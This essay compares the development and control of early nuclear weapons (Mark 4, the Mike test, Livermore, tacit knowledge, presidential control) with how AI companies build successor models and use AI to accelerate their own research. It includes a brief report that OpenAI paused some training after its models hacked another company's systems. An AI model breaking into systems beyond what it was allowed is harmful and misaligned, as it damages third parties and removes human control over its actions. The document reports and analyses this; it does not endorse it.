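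It is still hard to judge how much credit Teller and Ulam each deserve. Teller later played down Ulam's part. Hewlett and Duncan studied the question at length with access to secret files, but security rules kept the evidence out of their book, and they admit in the preface that they haven't given either man proper credit.

The problem was very hard, and Wellerstein takes the ten-year wait as a good sign of that, but the wait probably exaggerates the difficulty. Fitzpatrick's 1998 thesis on the Los Alamos programme, *Igniting the Light Elements*, gives other reasons for the delay. Computing and tritium were the obvious obstacles by 1949, and her chapter *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms* traces others to the military and to the Manhattan Project's temporary setup. Few people worked on the Super full-time, partly because the laboratory had nowhere to house more of them. Work on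 better fission bombs also took priority. A larger group might have discovered sooner that the Super was a dead end, though we can't know whether it would have found the alternative.

### Holloway builds it and Teller leaves

Once the idea existed, the engineering went quickly. During the summer of 1951 Richard Garwin, a 23-year-old physicist visiting from Chicago, turned it into a fairly detailed design for a test device. In September Bradbury put Holloway in charge of building it. Bradbury thought that Teller would be a bad administrator and that some of the staff would refuse to work under him. Teller got on badly with Holloway and soon left Los Alamos.

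Holloway's group had to organise physicists, machinists and outside companies to build a device unlike any earlier bomb. Its fuel had to stay liquid at a very low temperature, so much of the work was refrigeration engineering. Ford (2015) gives its estimated weight as 82 tons. The test, code-named Mike, took place at Eniwetok on 1 November 1952. The explosion was equivalent to 10.4 million tons of TNT, about 500 times the Nagasaki bomb. Teller watched for the shock on a seismograph in California.

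| | Mark 4 | Hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A bomb that had worked every time | A concept that better calculations had undermined |
| What was missing | Standard parts, a production system and better use of fissile material | A workable idea |
| Who supplied it | Los Alamos physicists and Sandia engineers | Ulam and Teller |
| Who led the engineering | Mostly younger staff under Bradbury, then a telephone company | Holloway, a physicist from wartime Los Alamos |
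| First test | April 1948 | November 1952 |

Holloway's appointment is only partly an example of somebody else engineering the originators' idea. Ulam and Teller reported their idea in March 1951, and other people delivered Mike 20 months later. But Holloway was a physicist who had been at Los Alamos during the war, and his project relied heavily on theorists. Bethe, who had at first refused to work on the hydrogen bomb, came back for part of 1952 to help with the calculations. The hydrogen bomb was a successor to the fission bomb, so according to the story the scientists' part should have been over.

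The science did not stop with Mike, which was far too heavy to be a practical weapon. Los Alamos tested a more compact design in March 1954, in a shot called Bravo. Although this was follow-on engineering, the designers had overlooked a nuclear reaction in the fuel, and the bomb exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, about two and a half times what they had predicted. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew later died.

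### Why a second laboratory opened

Teller was still interested in the hydrogen bomb when he left Los Alamos. He argued that the laboratory was too cautious and had too much other work, and that the country needed a second weapons laboratory to compete with it. Most of the General Advisory Committee disagreed. Good weapons physicists were scarce, and a new laboratory might take them from Los Alamos when Holloway needed them most.

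The Air Force helped settle the argument over a second weapons laboratory by threatening to set up its own. Ernest Lawrence, director of the University of California's Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, then offered the Atomic Energy Commission an easier choice, a branch of his laboratory on a disused naval air station at Livermore, about 40 miles east of San Francisco. It opened in September 1952 under Herbert York, a 30-year-old physicist. Los Alamos's hydrogen device, Mike, exploded two months later, which weakened one of the main arguments for Livermore, that Los Alamos couldn't be trusted to build a hydrogen bomb quickly.

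York's staff tried unusual designs to avoid repeating what Los Alamos was doing. The first Livermore device, tested in Nevada in March 1953, was so weak that it left part of its tower standing. The second also fizzled, and the laboratory's first hydrogen design produced about a tenth of its expected yield in 1954. The hydrogen bombs that accounted for the jump in the 1955 figures all came from Los Alamos.

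Livermore did better with small, light weapons. In 1956 Teller promised the Navy a warhead light enough for a submarine missile. Many people thought this too ambitious, but Livermore delivered one for Polaris in 1960. With two laboratories, the military could take an idea to one if the other turned it down. Each laboratory could also check the other's designs, which was valuable because secrecy kept out nearly every other qualified critic.

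It is harder to say whether the competition produced better weapons than a larger Los Alamos would have, because nobody tried the alternative. Two laboratories that need work also have a reason to propose more new weapons than anyone has asked for, and critics of the arms race made this complaint about Los Alamos and Livermore for decades.

Livermore also fits poorly with the idea that originators hand over their invention and step aside. Teller lost control of the engineering of his own idea, but within a year he had helped found the laboratory, where he could keep designing weapons, and he became its director in 1958.

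### Skill that nobody wrote down

Bradbury's staff struggled in 1947 to repeat wartime processes from thousands of reports because the reports lacked what sociologists call tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of it as knowledge that has not been, and perhaps cannot be, put into words or symbols, so documents alone cannot pass it on. People usually learn it by working alongside someone who already has it.

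In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, they argue, the world would in a qualified sense have uninvented the bomb. A country that wanted one again would have to do something closer to reinventing it than copying the old designs. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, they also say that we could lose the practical skills.

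Weapons designers described their work as a craft that took years to learn, in which they had to judge how far to trust their own computer calculations. The history of how the bomb spread suggests that even very good information was not enough by itself. The Soviet Union had detailed documents from Klaus Fuchs but did not test a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb until 1949. Britain had sent scientists to work at Los Alamos, but its first test came in October 1952.

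Those dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because both countries also had to obtain uranium and build reactors, which would have taken years even if every American designer had helped. Los Alamos in 1947 is better evidence for MacKenzie and Spinardi's case, because the laboratory already had plutonium, the original reports and some of the original staff, but still had trouble repeating its own work.

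An experiment at Livermore in the 1960s suggests the opposite. The laboratory tested whether a few capable physicists could design a credible bomb using only unclassified information. It recruited three young physicists because they knew little about nuclear weapons, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. By 1967 they had produced a design that the laboratory's experts judged credible.

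This is evidence against the claim that designers need an apprenticeship before their first design. But the three never had to build anything, and Bradbury's staff had got stuck on manufacture. When the three wanted to test part of their design, they described the test and Livermore's weapons experts calculated the results for them. They also knew from the start that such a bomb was possible, which nobody at Los Alamos had known in 1943.

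Spinardi (1998) later cautioned, in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, that people can always dispute what tacit knowledge consists of and how much it matters, and that they tend to take sides according to their interests. American designers had an obvious interest by then, because the United States had stopped nuclear testing in 1992 and those who wanted to resume it could argue that their skills would disappear without tests.

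The same thing had happened in the late 1940s, when the armed forces wanted to take charge of the stockpile. Bradbury, whose laboratory stood to lose influence, doubted that they had the talent to keep the bombs ready for use. Admiral William Parsons, who had run ordnance at wartime Los Alamos, replied in February 1948, in effect, that it didn't take an Einstein to assemble an atomic bomb. Bradbury had the stronger argument about the hand-made bombs then in storage, but Parsons's claim came closer to the truth with the Mark 4, because Sandia had replaced much of the specialists' skill with standard parts, manuals and checklists.

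## How are successor AI models engineered, and is it like the later weapons?

When Norris Bradbury's staff at Los Alamos wanted to repeat a wartime process in 1947, they had to work from old reports and the memories of a few remaining technicians. An AI company that wants to recreate last year's model can copy the weights or run the same code on the same data. Companies rarely want to do this, but they still have a better starting point for a successor than Los Alamos had, because much of the skill that went into the old model is preserved in working software.

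Fist, Khan and colleagues complain in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that people outside AI companies poorly understand how new skills come from better data, new algorithms, more reinforcement learning or sheer size.

### From one model to the next

A company has to decide early whether to keep the old base, the weights produced by pretraining. If it does, it can train them further on newer data or change only the post-training. If it wants a larger model or a different internal design, the old weights usually no longer fit, and the company has to restart pretraining from random numbers.

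Even then, the company can reuse its code for cleaning text, dividing the work among thousands of chips and restarting a run after a fault. Engineers can filter the old training text again and add to it. They also keep the practice problems and human ratings from the last round of post-training, and the evaluation sets, the questions and tasks used to check whether the new model beats the old one.

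Evaluation sets quickly stop being useful for choosing between candidate models, because every candidate starts to score close to full marks. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how it uses its own models, gives two examples. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, models went from low single digits to nearly the highest possible score in two years. On CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce the results of a published paper, they went from about 20 per cent to a similar level in fifteen months.

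Before a large run, the pretraining team does many small ones. Suppose it has two ideas about what mixture of data to use and can afford to try only one at full size. It trains a series of small models on each mixture, measures their errors and fits a curve to each series:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the error, C is the computing power and c is a level that the error can't go below. Because b is negative, the error falls towards c as C grows. The team chooses the mixture whose curve is lower at the full budget, even if that mixture did worse in the small runs. OpenAI fitted a curve of this kind to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and accurately predicted GPT-4's final error, though some of the model's skills were harder to predict.

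Post-training can then turn one base into several releases. The Chinese company DeepSeek is a useful example because it publishes its weights. In December 2024 it released V3, a chat model. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model made from the same base with reinforcement learning. In March it released an improved V3, changing only the post-training.

DeepSeek also used distillation to make cheaper models. It trained six much smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked answers from its own large model. One of the six reasoned considerably better than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained directly with reinforcement learning. It seems that a small model can learn things from a large model's answers that it would struggle to learn by trial and error, so a company can pay to develop a capability once and then sell it in several models at different prices.

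### Upgrades, larger bases and new methods

Successor models differ in how much they keep of what came before, and the later weapons did too.

| Kind of successor | What changes | AI example | Closest weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade of an existing base | Post-training, sometimes extra data | DeepSeek's March 2025 version of V3 | Mark 4 |
| Larger new base | Size, data and computing power, with much the same method | GPT-3 after GPT-2 | King, a very large fission bomb |
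| New method | How the model works or learns | The Transformer; o1 | Hydrogen bomb |

The Mark 4 bomb is only a rough match for an upgraded AI model, since it had new nuclear cores as well as standard parts. The King bomb is a better match for a larger base model, because it enlarged the older design and still got all its power from fission. The United States tested it in November 1952, two weeks after the Mike hydrogen device, partly as insurance in case the hydrogen bomb failed. King exploded with the force of about 500,000 tons of TNT, which was 25 times the force of the Nagasaki bomb. Mike's explosion was about 500 times as powerful as Nagasaki's.

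GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many weights as GPT-2 and worked in much the same way. Nobody knows at what size enlarging a language model stops improving it, or whether it ever does. Anthropic acknowledges that the upward trends it has seen in model performance could level off, and that progress might then require a replacement for the Transformer. It thinks this is unlikely because none of the trends it has seen have leveled off yet.

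A new method can build on old engineering. The hydrogen bomb needed a fission bomb to set it off, and OpenAI could apply o1's new kind of training to a pretrained model of a familiar type. A method can also be used by people who didn't discover it, as Holloway's work on the hydrogen bomb showed. OpenAI built its first GPT about a year after Google published the Transformer, and didn't need Google's permission.

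### Anthropic's year and the seven years after Trinity

Anthropic released many models in 2026, so the table omits several, including Opus 5, which came out in July. The table's details come from the company's account and three later articles: *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi) and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

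| Date | Claude model | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Suggested a better next step than a human researcher in 51% of selected cases |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Completed software tasks that take people 12 hours, about half the time |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Reached 64% on the next-step test, and tasks of at least 16 hours |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Staff said it made them about six times as productive |
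| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | Anthropic put its progress at 1.5 times the earlier pace or more |
| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic judged, with some doubt, that the model did not meet its threshold for automated research |

The bomb programme moved much more slowly than AI development. Nearly three years passed between the Trinity test in July 1945 and the first test of the Mark 4's new cores in April 1948, and the Mike and King tests came another four and a half years later. A new weapon needed fissile material, factories and a large expedition to test it, whereas a company can test an AI model every day and copy it as often as it likes.

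Counting releases exaggerates the difference, though, because most of Anthropic's were probably more like the Mark 4 than the hydrogen bomb. Anthropic doesn't say which of its models share a base model. Zvi concedes that someone who looked only at the public models could see a steady rate of progress with one jump at Mythos. Either a larger base model or a better method could produce that pattern.

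Public releases also lag behind internal development. The Indian Express describes three unreleased Anthropic models, known to outsiders only as Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended in July, August–September and September–October 2026, respectively.

Pretraining the next base model is still a separate step that a company can postpone. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article that quotes Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at length, reports that he has moved this step from November to January to make the model more secure and more reliable in behaving as intended. A six-week delay would hardly have mattered to the development of the hydrogen bomb, but Amodei calls this one "very substantial" because the leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

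### Do successors need the original team?

Google can evidently make good models without most of the people who wrote the Transformer paper, of whom only Noam Shazeer has returned. It released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker, and Google says the last of them ranks first on an outside index of coding agents. But Google still had thousands of other researchers, who could read the published paper. It also made Shazeer one of Gemini's technical leaders when he came back, so it must have thought the original people still had something to offer.

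The departures from OpenAI looked more serious at the time. In 2024, after Ilya Sutskever left, the essayist Gwern asked in *Is OpenAI OK?* whether the company had already lost what made it special. Gwern thought OpenAI had beaten much richer competitors around 2020 because a few people, including Sutskever, Alec Radford, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, had the taste to bet on scaling just as it began to work. Most of them had since left. In Gwern's view, once everyone knew that scaling worked, continuing it took money rather than genius, so OpenAI could look more successful every year and still miss the next big idea. Gwern thought the company was either fine or already dying, with few possibilities in between.

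OpenAI found at least one more big idea, the one behind o1, which it released later that year. This only partly answers Gwern, who had said that a rumoured OpenAI project called Q* might be great work. Press reports later linked Q* to o1, so the people who left may have started it. OpenAI has since stayed at the frontier, with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, caught up with it, as Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes when discussing the two companies' revenue. OpenAI is doing well but has lost the lead that those people gave it, which is close to the middle course Gwern thought unlikely.

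Gwern's argument about taste has held up better than the forecast. Gwern was responding to the suggestion that the rest of the work might be mostly engineering, and replied that nobody had shown the current path to be the best one. Gwern added that a company without taste would recognise a better path only after someone else had proved it. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu published what Gwern considers the first modern paper on scaling laws, but Baidu did not become the leader.

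Upgrades and larger base models don't seem to depend on the founders. It is harder to tell from the history whether new methods do, because there have been few and because companies can copy a published one.

### Models that help to build their successors

Each Claude model writes code and runs experiments for the next one. The weapons programme had no equivalent, because a Mark 4 bomb could not help anyone design a hydrogen bomb. Recursive self-improvement would mean an AI system could design and build its successor with no human help. Anthropic says it has not reached that point, and publishes several figures on its progress towards it.

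In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure counts production code that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90 per cent or more, which include scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

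Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to estimate what an eightfold rise in code implies for research, though some of his colleagues disagree with his model. One argument in the discussion of his estimate is that other work limits the gain from faster coding. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code and half on everything else, and each piece of code still needs as much other work as before. Even if coding took no time, they could only double their output. An eightfold rise must therefore mean that the other work has also become faster, or that people now write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Anthropic has examples of the latter. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of error. The fixes were useful, but the supervising engineer thought they would have taken a person four years, and nobody would have spent that long on them.

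Staff surveys are even harder to interpret. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic researchers gave a median estimate that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects that the real figure was lower. In May, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier staff survey in the company's February risk report, and concluded that the survey offered little evidence about risk. By October, estimates in informal Slack polls had reached twelve times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called those polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because a gain in one person's output doesn't mean an equal gain for the whole company.

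By Anthropic's own index, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale used, which Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. Claude counts as leading at AL4, where it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3 it does large parts of the work under close direction. More than 90 per cent of the work in August was at one of these two levels, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. The tasks that Claude leads may also be the easier ones, so its share of the progress may be smaller than its share of the work.

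OpenAI made a broader claim in September, when it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed someone to step in. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI's announcement also mentioned pausing some training after its models had hacked another company's systems. OpenAI wants a full AI researcher by March 2028.

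### Can the models do the hard part?

Ord's division between insight and grind helps interpret these figures, because the strongest results are nearly all for grind. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of speeding up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The goal and scoring method are fixed, so the model can keep trying. Anthropic warns that these are not speed-ups of real training.

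In a second experiment, Claude had more freedom. Several agents proposed and ran their own experiments on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, about ten times what two people work in a week, and cost roughly $18,000. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

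The next-step figures in the table above come from a more direct test of judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the two choices. It rated Mythos Preview's choice better 64 per cent of the time, but the researchers' choices in this set were all mistakes. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20 per cent of the time.

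Anthropic replies that this may not matter much, because ideas like the Transformer come years apart and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is a fair description of upgrades and larger base models. It also reverses the popular story about the bomb, because machines are taking over the engineering while people still choose what to work on. But it is little help with a successor that needs a new method, as the hydrogen bomb did.

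### Is progress actually faster?

All this help should make the models improve faster. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for such acceleration, which Zinner describes in detail. The company meets it if it sees or expects progress at twice the pace it would manage without much help from AI, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the change, and the trend seems likely to produce even greater acceleration. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough by itself.

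In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two and was fairly confident that the faster progress of 2025 had mainly other causes. METR, which saw an unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

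METR published a second, larger study on the same day, after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and about 15 interviews. It estimates that by October the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the reason. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. Doubling the pace adds an extra year's progress, at the old rate, to each year. AI would supply 0.8 of that extra year, so without AI Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

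The estimate depends heavily on the data and method used. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. It also relies on unreleased models. Anthropic's estimate went from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 system card to 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, and METR got 1.9 by adding newer models that nobody outside could test. The benchmarks cover tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI has improved most on those tasks.

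Readers can't check much of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He may well be right, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already said that nearly all the evidence on automated AI research comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

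On 10 November, five days after METR's studies, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had said in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model probably didn't meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, as Zinner observes, but Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected. Its August finding is therefore out of date, but the evidence doesn't yet clearly show a doubling.

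### What could slow the loop

Even if a new model speeds up research, the next improvement may not arrive sooner, because it may take more work. Suppose the model doubles the speed of research. If the next improvement of the same size takes three times as much work as the last, it will take one and a half times as long to arrive. If it takes only one and a half times as much work, it will arrive in three-quarters of the time. Nobody outside the companies has good figures for how quickly the work gets harder.

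Computing power could also run short. If better algorithms do stop helping once hardware becomes the limit, a million more AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study, and it has no confidence in this conclusion.

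Anthropic found that human review became a bottleneck once Claude was producing so much code. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that an internal Anthropic study, published in October, found that interactive agents spend about 80 per cent of their sessions waiting for someone to answer or approve something. Setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 to 22 per cent of interactive sessions between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced could take more than half the working week.

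Removing people from the loop would make it faster, but Anthropic has added a short delay. It now waits 14 days before using any newly trained model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work, so that staff have time to study the model first.

The October study also has some bearing on the craft knowledge that Los Alamos nearly lost. Between January 2025 and June 2026, beginners fell from 27 to 9 per cent of Anthropic's new technical staff, according to the Russian report *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). The company was also growing and reorganising during this period, so the study can't show that AI was the cause. If it was, AI has left Anthropic with fewer people learning the work as beginners, and the skill the company most needs from them is knowing which problems are worth the effort. One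 Anthropic employee said of days when everything breaks without explanation, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

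## Who controlled the bomb, and by what means?

The bombs that Bradbury and Parsons were arguing about in 1948 belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, and only the president could order the commission to hand any over to the armed forces. Neither a laboratory director nor an admiral could decide alone what the programme should build, what it could spend, when it should stop or how the country would use the results. A few officials had held most of those powers since late 1941, more than a year before Los Alamos opened.

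### Direction

In October 1941 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research, briefed Roosevelt on the MAUD report, in which British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible. Bush mentioned that British scientists also advised on how to use such a weapon. According to Ord, Roosevelt decided against giving American scientists that role. He limited policy decisions to himself, Bush, James Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall. Bush then told the atomic scientists to make the bomb and leave policy alone. His diaries show that he was partly trying to silence two leading physicists, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton.

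Ord thinks this was a big mistake, because the scientists did much of the best thinking about atomic policy and the politicians spent very little time on it. He would have asked the scientists for written advice and made clear that nobody had to follow it. Roosevelt and Bush did discuss "after-war control" at some length that October, but OSTI notes that there was no follow-up.

The members of the policy group were busy running the war. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account that Groves commissioned, lists only Wallace, Stimson and Bush at the group's meeting of 16 December 1941. In September 1942 Stimson therefore set up a Military Policy Committee to supervise Groves. According to Surf Wiki's *Military Policy Committee*, Stimson suggested seven or nine members, but Groves wanted three because he could keep three people well informed. Bush became chairman,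 with Conant as his alternate, and an admiral and a general filled the other two seats.

In December 1942, Bush's *Present Status and Future Program* asked Wallace, Stimson and Marshall for at least $315 million and for clear instructions on what to share with the British. Groves and the committee planned the work, and the president and his advisers approved and funded it.

Even Bush had little say when Roosevelt chose to act alone. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it, because he hoped this would avoid an arms race. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt and that Churchill then refused. Roosevelt can't have been firmly convinced, because in September 1944 he and Churchill signed a secret note that rejected telling the world about the bomb and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. They also agreed that they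 "might perhaps, after mature consideration" use the bomb against Japan.

Bush complained about Roosevelt's dealings with Churchill that month in a memo to Conant, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944). He was appalled that the president had thought the matter only partly through, without consulting the Americans who had studied it. After Roosevelt died, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the September note, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy.

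### Money, ore, patents and clearances

The government paid for the plants and owned what they produced. In 1944, a physicist who wanted to experiment with plutonium had to get it from the Army, since nobody else was making it in quantity. DuPont built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, and gave up any claim to patents on the work.

Uranium ore was harder to monopolise. The United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, which slowed the Soviet programme. But Ord points out that low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control for long. Soviet troops also found uranium in Germany, which allowed the Soviet Union to start its first plutonium-producing reactor about a year earlier.

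Patents were a less obvious means of control. Picker (2014) describes two kinds of contract that Bush's research office used. Under the long form, a contractor could patent its inventions as long as the government had free use of them for defence. Under the short form, the government decided whether anyone would patent an invention and who would hold the rights. According to an official history by the Manhattan District, officials adopted the short form because Roosevelt had ordered control of the project through patents. Bush's office held the rights.

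Wellerstein's *Patenting the bomb* (2008) describes the government's secret attempt to acquire a monopoly on the patents for both nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. Its lawyers filed applications that no examiner would read, and the patent office stamped them secret and locked them in a vault. In an NPR report carried by WVIA (2008), Wellerstein says the government came out of the war owning patents on practically everything in atomic research. He also notes that some people saw this as a major security risk after the war, because Groves had divided up the project's knowledge and hidden it behind code names, and the patent lawyers had then written it all out and put it in one place.

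Some inventions were patented before the project began. Enrico Fermi and his colleagues in Rome patented the use of slow neutrons in the 1930s, a process that the whole programme later used. *Slow Neutrons* follows their quarrel with the government over royalties. Although Fermi had helped to build the first reactor, he had to negotiate for years to be paid. They settled in 1953 for $300,000.

Security clearances gave the government control over people. Groves had a good deal of freedom in granting them, as he admitted when he handed over to the new Atomic Energy Commission. In *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) reprints a letter in which Groves tells its chairman, David Lilienthal, that he had cleared some people despite doubts about their loyalty because he needed their knowledge. Groves wrote that Lilienthal could now get rid of them. Lilienthal replied that Groves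 had kept these people on long after Hiroshima, so he couldn't have thought them very dangerous. Wellerstein thinks both men were protecting themselves from blame. The letter also implies that scientists whose loyalty was in doubt could keep their clearances for as long as the project needed them.

### Why the work went on after Germany's defeat

The scientists once had something like a veto. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller worried that a bomb might set off fusion in the air or the oceans and burn the planet. Compton later recalled thinking it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that risk. Further calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that it couldn't happen. Ord is glad they checked, but secrecy ruled out outside review, and people who wanted the bomb for their country had a motive to accept a reassuring answer. He also doubts that a few scientists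 in one country were entitled to settle the question for everyone else.

Germany's failure to build a bomb was a much weaker reason to stop, at least for the people in charge. By about the start of December 1944, Groves was convinced that Germany had no bomb. Stan Norris, his biographer, writes in a comment on Wellerstein's article that Groves tried to limit who knew this so that the scientists would keep working.

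Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British mission at Los Alamos, heard about it anyway. He had joined the project to deter Hitler, so he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He says in *Rotblat Account* that the head of intelligence at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat could prove that much of the file was invented. The officer conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so his colleagues heard only that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

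The usual account, that Rotblat left the Manhattan Project on principle, comes from an article he published in 1985. His biographer Andrew Brown argues that he was also pushed. Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists on the project who wanted to return to France and their former boss, a Communist. James Chadwick, who led the British mission, could simplify matters by removing everyone who wasn't British, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish nationality. Wellerstein, who reports Brown's argument, doesn't think it casts doubt on Rotblat's convictions. Rotblat said in an interview for the National Security Archive that he had suspected soon after arriving that Germany couldn't manage such an effort, but had stayed in case it found a shortcut.

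Rotblat recalled that the most common reason others stayed was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide how to use it. Hans Bethe gave a similar but kinder account in 1954, in testimony reprinted in Polenberg (2002), *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. He said that he and his colleagues only started thinking about the moral implications when the bomb was dropped on Japan.

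A walkout might have delayed the bomb, but only the president could have cancelled it. When Truman took office in April 1945, the weapon was nearly finished and the country was still at war with Japan. James Byrnes, soon to be his secretary of state, told Leo Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for the two billion dollars spent. Ord calls this a terrible reason to drop the bomb, and it's hard to disagree, but it helps explain why so few people in Washington supported stopping.

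### The decision to use it

In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a temporary body to advise on the bomb and on postwar atomic policy. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) says that he acted with Truman's approval. The members included Bush, Conant and Byrnes, and a scientific panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton advised them. Fehner and Gosling describe the committee's meeting on 1 June with executives from DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide. That day the committee decided to recommend using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Over lunch the day before, members had discussed and rejected a harmless demonstration.

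Compton reported this to his staff in Chicago, where the project's reactor research was based. A committee of seven under the chemist-physicist James Franck quickly wrote a reply. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that the United States could keep neither the science nor the uranium to itself, and they expected other countries to overcome its head start in three or four years. They concluded that only an international agreement could offer real protection, and that a surprise attack on Japan would make other countries less willing to trust the United States when it proposed one. They wanted the bomb demonstrated in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations.

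They had a second argument for readers who thought an agreement was hopeless. If an arms race was coming anyway, the United States should delay its start, because in five or six years it could build a large stockpile while its rivals were still guessing whether a bomb would work. Their forecast was good, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. They may have underestimated how much the Soviets already knew from spies, which would have made a delay less useful.

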